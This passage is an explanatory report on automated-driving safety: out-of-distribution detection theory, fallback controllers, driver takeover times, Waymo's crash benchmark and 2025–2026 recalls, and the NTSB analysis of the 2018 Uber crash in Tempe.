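Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether these difficulties are temporary. They call detection learnable if some training method gets closer to the best available detector as it receives more ordinary data, regardless of which novel inputs appear or how common they are. They prove that no method can do this for all possible combinations of ordinary and novel data.

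The difficulty arises where data from ordinary and novel situations overlap. Suppose a sensor reading is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in ordinary situations and between 9 and 19 in novel ones, and let α be the share of situations that are novel. A detector that flags readings above 10 misses a tenth of the novel situations, so its overall error is 0.1α. A detector that flags readings above 9 catches every novel situation but wrongly flags a tenth of the ordinary ones, so its error is 0.1(1 − α). The first detector has the lower error when α is below one half, and the second when α is above one half.

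The training data contain only ordinary readings, so they look the same whatever α is. A training method therefore can't use them to choose between detectors, and more data of the same kind won't help. In practice a maker may know that α is small, which is enough to choose the detector in this example. But the maker also doesn't know where the novel readings lie, and can't learn that from the training data either.

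Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even after the overlap is removed, and that for a standard type of neural network it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition, but the number of possible images is so large that this is little help in practice. Fang and colleagues are more positive about detecting images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style, which fits the benchmark results for far inputs. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

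The later journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to the measures that benchmarks use and keeps the impossibility results. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that such theory is much more pessimistic than practical results warrant. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition. This only partly helps a maker, which may not know which case it is in and therefore whether it has enough data.

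### Switching to a simpler controller

In run-time assurance, a complex controller, perhaps a learned one, drives the car while a monitor tracks the car's state. The monitor switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still prevent harm. This method doesn't require determining whether an input is novel.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, and its simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The monitor checks the situation every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, so the car can travel another 8 m before it starts braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while a stationary obstacle is still at least 48 m away. The states from which the car can still stop form an invariant set, and the complex controller can take any action while the car stays within that set.

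As with a predictive safety filter, nobody has to predict how the complex controller will fail. But engineers must know several other things in advance:

- How well the simple controller works in the worst conditions. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 48 m hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.
- How accurately the monitor can measure the state. If it uses the same radar as the complex controller, dirt on the cover can disable both.
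- How long the switch takes.
- Which end state is safe. A stopped car may be on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

Engineers can leave a larger margin by always assuming a wet road, so that the monitor switches at about 75 m. The car will then brake for many obstacles that the complex controller would have steered around, which is another kind of false alarm.

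An out-of-distribution detector can supplement the monitor when the monitor gets its information about the system's state from a learned component. If the camera software doesn't recognise a person, the monitor receives data showing an empty road, and an alarm about an unusual image may be the only warning. The safety argument then has to account for the detector's misses and false alarms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

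When engineers cannot build a simple controller for every emergency, they often leave the remaining emergencies to a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this may not work. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

She starts from the premise that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

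Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After years of watching the system run, an expert may control the process like a novice. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to act at once can't do.

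Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was not watching the road. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Training helps only partly, because instructors can't simulate faults that nobody knows about. "Ironies of Automation" therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice at solving problems. Its final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

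Her paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how often takeovers fail. She recommends that if a process can fail within a few seconds and the consequences would be unacceptable, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible, the process should not be built. Many emergencies on the road develop within a few seconds.

### How long drivers take

In conditionally automated driving, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches its limit or the obstacle. Experimenters usually put a participant in a driving simulator, give them something to do, issue a request and measure how long they take to first brake, steer or press a button.

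Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79. (The longest came from a study with a 60-second countdown.) They also compared conditions within the same study:

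| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with free hands instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

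Drivers take over from an automated system more slowly when they have more time to do so. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. With more time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seats. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of danger, and several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered violently.

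Designers need to know how long the slowest drivers take to resume control, and average times are a poor guide to this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists results from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues. In medium traffic during a phone conversation, older drivers took 3.25 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and younger drivers took 3.70 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail as takeover times usually do, about 2% of the older drivers would need more than 7 seconds, compared with 0.5% of the younger ones, even though the older drivers were faster on average.

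Even these percentages may be too low, because the averages in such studies leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't show what time budget is safe.

Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits every driver. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, an approach they describe as promising but in need of further research. A longer budget is not always better, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The car also has to detect its limit sooner. At 100 km/h, it must recognise the problem 194 m ahead to give the driver 7 seconds, and 278 m ahead to give 10 seconds.

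### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars, and it isn't clear whether people respond faster or slower in simulators than they would on the road. Participants know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower. They also know a request to take over is coming, which makes them faster.

In two recent experiments at Delft University of Technology, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and 7 seconds before a collision. In the first, each participant took over nine times. An owner who gets one such request a year is in a very different position. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges this problem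 in its own simulator experiments and notes that real reaction times may be longer. The one-second gain from a first to a second takeover also suggests this.

Yet the road figures that Liang and colleagues cite are shorter, with a mean of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. If most of these drivers were professional testers watching the road, as seems likely, the mean can't be used to estimate how quickly a private owner reading a book would take over.

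Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary drivers on real roads. The cars steered and controlled their own speed, but the drivers had to supervise them (Level 2 automation) and mostly took over without a request. Wang and Zhou selected 6,206 takeovers from 16,446 recordings by 364 drivers, choosing those in which the car was only keeping its lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the selected takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the assistance switched off.

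Wang and Zhou then looked at the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the gap was closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

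The time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the gap is 30 m and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes 2 m/s² harder than the car ahead, the gap stops shrinking at 5 m, but the time to collision still drops to about 2.2 seconds before it recovers. For it to rise immediately, the driver would have to brake more than 10²/30 ≈ 3.3 m/s² harder than the car ahead.

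Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 43% the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40% of these rapid approaches, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the logged data on the vehicle ahead did not match the video, for example because the vehicle appeared in the log late or not at all. Wang and Zhou can't tell which part of the system was responsible.

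The results show that drivers who supervise their cars often step in unprompted, though Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest otherwise. But the dataset contains only recordings centred on a takeover, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't. Remote staff have a further difficulty because many cars can request help at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

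## Operating records of robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi has no driver on board to step in unprompted, so its record shows how the software performs with only occasional help from remote staff. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes an unusually detailed record of this kind. The company grew out of Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These were still its latest figures in late November:

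| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected from its benchmark for the same distance, or about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The same cars could easily have had one or six by chance. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

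The count could also be slightly off. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 91%.

Waymo does not report a separate rate for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's finding that such a comparison would need at least 275 million miles without a death.

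### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only data on passenger vehicles and the types of road its robotaxis use, leaving out freeways. It then makes several adjustments that each affect the result.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company logs only its own cars' miles, so its crash rate is like the per-driver rate. Comparing it with total crashes divided by total miles would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

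Waymo also weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because crash rates vary between and within cities. Per mile, human drivers in San Francisco have serious crashes about four times as often as those in Phoenix. With this weighting, a fleet that drives mostly in dense city centres is compared with people driving there.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for this. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the 95% figure is unaffected.

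Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fair, but if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash appears in neither rate. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do.

### Objections to the comparison

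Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, though in papers that Waymo counts among its own safety publications. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because Waymo offers its mileage and crash lists for download and must report the crashes to NHTSA. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes a separate analysis of the federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because more of its cars were on the road. Such analyses depend on Waymo's own reports.

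The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing robotaxis with it therefore shows what happens when they replace average driving, not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Two other objections, that robotaxis are newer than the average car and that they sometimes drive empty, matter less. In an analysis of 25 million miles of insurance data by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% below those for all cars and 90% below those for recent models. Empty trips lower injury counts because nobody is inside to be hurt, but airbags deploy in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

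Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. Koopman and Widen warned that overall figures can hide a greater risk to pedestrians, but Waymo's do not. The weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 predicted. At intersections, there were 15 against 404 predicted. The difference is probably partly because the figures include every crash regardless of fault, and a careful driver can avoid running a red light but can't do much about being hit from behind.

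A more serious limitation is that Waymo pools all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling can hide the effect of a bad update. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and an update makes it as dangerous as human drivers, or about twenty times as dangerous as before. After four weeks, the fleet would have had three or four extra serious crashes, and the published figure would still show a reduction of about 90%.

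### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets because it has driven too little on freeways. It began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On 11 April 2026, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo describes these events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned the closures, but the cars did not recognise the signs. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

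On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs and lights.

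Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a recall like this, the cars stay on the road while the company notifies NHTSA of a defect and changes the software, in this case by download. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered them. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

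The problem came back in the autumn, when cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These entries presumably include those of three cars that drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a robotaxi in San Francisco briefly drove on the shoulder of Interstate 280 while trying to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

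Waymo then narrowed its operating scope to keep its cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department's spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem at the end of the month.

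The ban is consistent with the 95% figure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in autumn, and its benchmark excludes freeways anyway. The regulator was judging the danger to road workers before anyone had been hurt.

Construction zones are a familiar hazard, and Waymo had evidently planned for them. It describes its changes as improvements to the cars' recognition and priorities, which implies that the earlier software already had some of both. The spring incursions therefore count as foreseen failures in which the safeguard did not work, even if nobody at Waymo had thought of a car entering a closed lane to avoid something else. That detail matters little, because a separate check on every lane change could keep the car out of coned-off lanes whatever the reason for the manoeuvre.

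By the autumn the failure was even more clearly foreseeable, because the June software was supposed to prevent it. The three incursions on 9 November were also partly an accepted risk, because Waymo knew about the earlier ones and chose to reduce its cars' exposure to closures instead of stopping freeway trips.

### The same fault in every car

Seven human drivers entering the same roadworks on one day would probably mean that the signs are confusing, but seven robotaxis could do so even if the signs are clear, because they all run the same software.

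The recall filings reflect this. For each of the first three recalls below, Waymo estimates that 100% of the vehicles have the defect (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025; NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026; and the June filing). The November counts are from Rivers.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | New software, November 2025 |
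| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Narrower operating scope until a fix was ready |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | New software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had stopped them by hand | New software, by 6 November 2026 |

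Not all of these numbers are fleet sizes. The June recall, for example, covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Press reports round the numbers, so the June figure also appears as "nearly 3,900".

The school bus recall shows most clearly how one change can affect a whole fleet. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars did stop, but they also had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The two functions worked together without known trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

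Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had spread widely through the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. A fault shared by a whole fleet can at least be corrected quickly, whereas no authority could correct a bad habit in 3,067 human drivers in under two weeks.

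But it isn't clear that the correction was enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

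The later incidents may not all share the original cause. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a January 2026 case in which a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

Waymo had also foreseen that its cars might pass a stopped school bus, but the safeguard failed. The cars had stopped or were stopping before they passed, so they had a rule for school buses, and a second rule overrode it. Waymo might have caught the August fault by replaying recorded school bus encounters with the new software before releasing it. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which suggests it was considering whether the risk was acceptable as well as how to remove it.

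Shared software also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. The 13 freeway incursions of spring 2026 fell within a 38-day period, but all of them happened on three days. Counting each of those days as a single event, Waymo would need 38 days without an incursion after a fix to support it with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If the 13 incursions had been independent, at a rate of about one every three days, nine days would have been enough. The 38-day figure is probably a little too high, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the three days fell within fewer than 38 days of normal freeway driving.

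### Flood water, hand signals and a power cut

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to the recall filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The car identified the hazard but responded too weakly, so this was again a foreseen failure with a failed safeguard. Waymo may have designed the car this way because stopping on a fast road also risks a rear-end collision, but it gives no cause in the filing.

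On the same day, Waymo excluded more times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but required an amended report fully describing the final remedy. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions had probably not been enough. Its first measure was probably also not enough on freeways in November, when Waymo tried to steer its cars away from closures and ended up stopping all freeway trips.

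A company can quickly narrow the conditions its robotaxis are designed to drive in, without new software. But it has to know where the excluded conditions are, and flooding and roadwork change faster than maps are updated, so a ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce than a ban on freeways with a closed lane.

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer directing traffic stopped a robotaxi, and then crossing traffic blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The robotaxi had lost track of a person it still needed to account for, as the Cruise car had in 2023.

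The car obeyed the signal at first, so Waymo had foreseen that officers might direct traffic. It seems to have missed that an order still applies when the officer is out of sight, which anyone who has watched police direct traffic could have pointed out. This failure therefore fits best under "foreseeable but not foreseen", though Waymo's internal hazard list might include it.

In December 2025, a fire caused a major power cut in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Many Waymo cars sent requests for remote help at once, and many stalled at intersections. HeadTopics reports that they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, that Waymo had to shut down its service, and that staff retrieved at least 63 cars by hand.

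Remote help works well when cars need it at different times, but simultaneous requests can overwhelm it. If 800 cars each need help once every eight hours, and each request takes one minute of a worker's time, the fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which two workers can just about handle. If traffic lights fail and every car needs help once every five minutes, the fleet makes 9,600 requests an hour, enough to keep 160 workers busy.

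A single dark traffic light is a routine problem, and Waymo had planned for its cars to ask for help with one. It seems to have had no plan for hundreds of dark lights at once. A competent analyst could have anticipated this, because power cuts regularly black out whole districts and an overloaded phone network had already stranded large numbers of robotaxis. This failure, too, looks foreseeable but not foreseen. If Waymo did anticipate it but employed too few people to respond, it belongs with the failed safeguards instead.

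All of these failures were foreseeable at the time. This is some evidence that robotaxi companies have more to gain from better safeguards and tests than from imagining stranger hazards. The evidence is not strong, because the sample includes only failures that became public and that a regulator could easily describe. People also overestimate how foreseeable a failure was once they know it happened.

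### Events outside the crash record

The 24 known freeway incursions of 2026 and the school bus violations covered by the 2025 recall led to no reported collisions, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash rates. A fleet's crash record can remain excellent while a dangerous driving behavior spreads, until that behavior causes a collision.

Near misses come to light less systematically. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry after a media report that one car had crossed in front of a stopped bus. Video of the robotaxi on Interstate 280 circulated on social media before the state announced its ban. Waymo's internal monitoring catches more of these events, as it did on 22 September 2025, but outsiders learn about them mainly when the company chooses to report them or a regulator asks.

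Companies may report incidents publicly without reporting how often their cars were in situations where one could have happened. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the spring and 11 times in the autumn, over periods of about the same length. If they drove past three times as many closures in the autumn, the June software had cut the rate by more than two thirds, but if they drove past the same number, it had done almost nothing. The recall documents don't give the number of closures the cars passed safely, so nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

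The record also provides little evidence about how the cars would perform in places unlike those where they have already driven. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. Its first 12 months on freeways revealed a problem with roadworks that had not appeared in years of driving on surface streets, which also have roadworks.

Comparing Waymo with another operator would help show which of these problems are specific to Waymo and which come with the technology, but the data are lacking. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amazon's Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. But calculating a crash rate requires the number of driverless miles in each area, which the federal crash reports don't contain. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute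 for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for publishing its miles and crashes and said he hoped other companies would do the same.

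## Accident investigations and the models used to read them

Crash rates measure how often a fleet's cars hurt people, but they don't explain how any one crash happened. For that, investigators reconstruct the crash from recorded data, tests at the scene and interviews. One of the most detailed public reconstructions for an automated car is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

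The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign blame. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet farther on.

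| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Nowhere |
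| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected her from about 350 feet away and kept detecting her until the crash. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's past positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

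The software therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that had only just appeared. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, the label was wrong, and it predicted that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Extending a line through her successive positions, without classifying her, would probably have shown several seconds earlier that she was heading for the car's lane.

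The software also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber had foreseen that pedestrians would jaywalk. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. But Uber did not account for this hazard in the software.

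### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second, during which it was meant to check whether the danger was real. The operator could take over in that time, but no alert prompted her to. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

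After the delay, the software would brake at its maximum allowed force only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The delay, which people tend to remember, probably mattered less than it seems to. Under Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed more than a second to reach full permitted force. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking at once within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. That could have saved her life, but a prediction made two seconds earlier would have helped far more.

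### The factory brakes and the operator

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. Uber solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority.

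With the factory system off, the operator was the only remaining safeguard. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch where the crash later happened. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

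Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. A new tablet made taking notes easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in the field.

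The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

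### Looking for the broken link

The oldest way to read a crash is as a chain of events in which one link broke. Anyone who reads Tempe this way can test each link by asking what would have happened if it had held:

| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | No crash, or a milder one | The NTSB's estimate of her time to react |
| The Volvo system stays on | No crash in 17 of 20 versions | Volvo's simulation |
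| The car runs Uber's software of September 2018 | No crash | Uber's simulation |
| The software brakes without the one-second delay | Impact at 30 to 35 mph | The rough calculation above |

Three of the four changes would probably have been enough on their own. The chain therefore shows where someone could have prevented the crash, but it can't show which of the three failures was the real cause. Choosing the operator is a decision about what to emphasise. An investigator with the same facts could have named Uber's reliance on a lone, unsupervised observer as the probable cause and the phone as a contributing factor. (Who should answer for the death in law is a separate question.)

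*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research body, traces how such models developed. Stanton argues that methods that break an accident into a sequence tend to lead investigators to look for faulty components and stress human error. The warning is fair, though the table above shows that a sequence does not have to end with the person at the wheel.

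### Looking for missing constraints

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), replaces the chain of events with layers of control. Each layer is supposed to keep the one below it within safe limits, which the model calls constraints, and needs feedback on whether it is succeeding. Under STAMP, an accident happens because somebody failed to set or enforce a constraint, or because the feedback was wrong or missing. STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, applies the same theory before an accident happens.

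Applied to the NTSB's facts, the model gives a picture like this:

| Who controls | Constraint | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Keep clear of anything that may enter the lane | A memory of where each object had been |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in time | Any signal that she had stopped watching |
| Uber's managers | Make sure that operators watch | Regular checks of the video |
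| Arizona and federal regulators | Allow only tests with adequate safeguards | Any review of Uber's test plans |

Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept a person in the car. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require them to, and it did not publish any evaluation of the reports it received. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 developers had submitted a safety report, while 62 held test permits in California alone.

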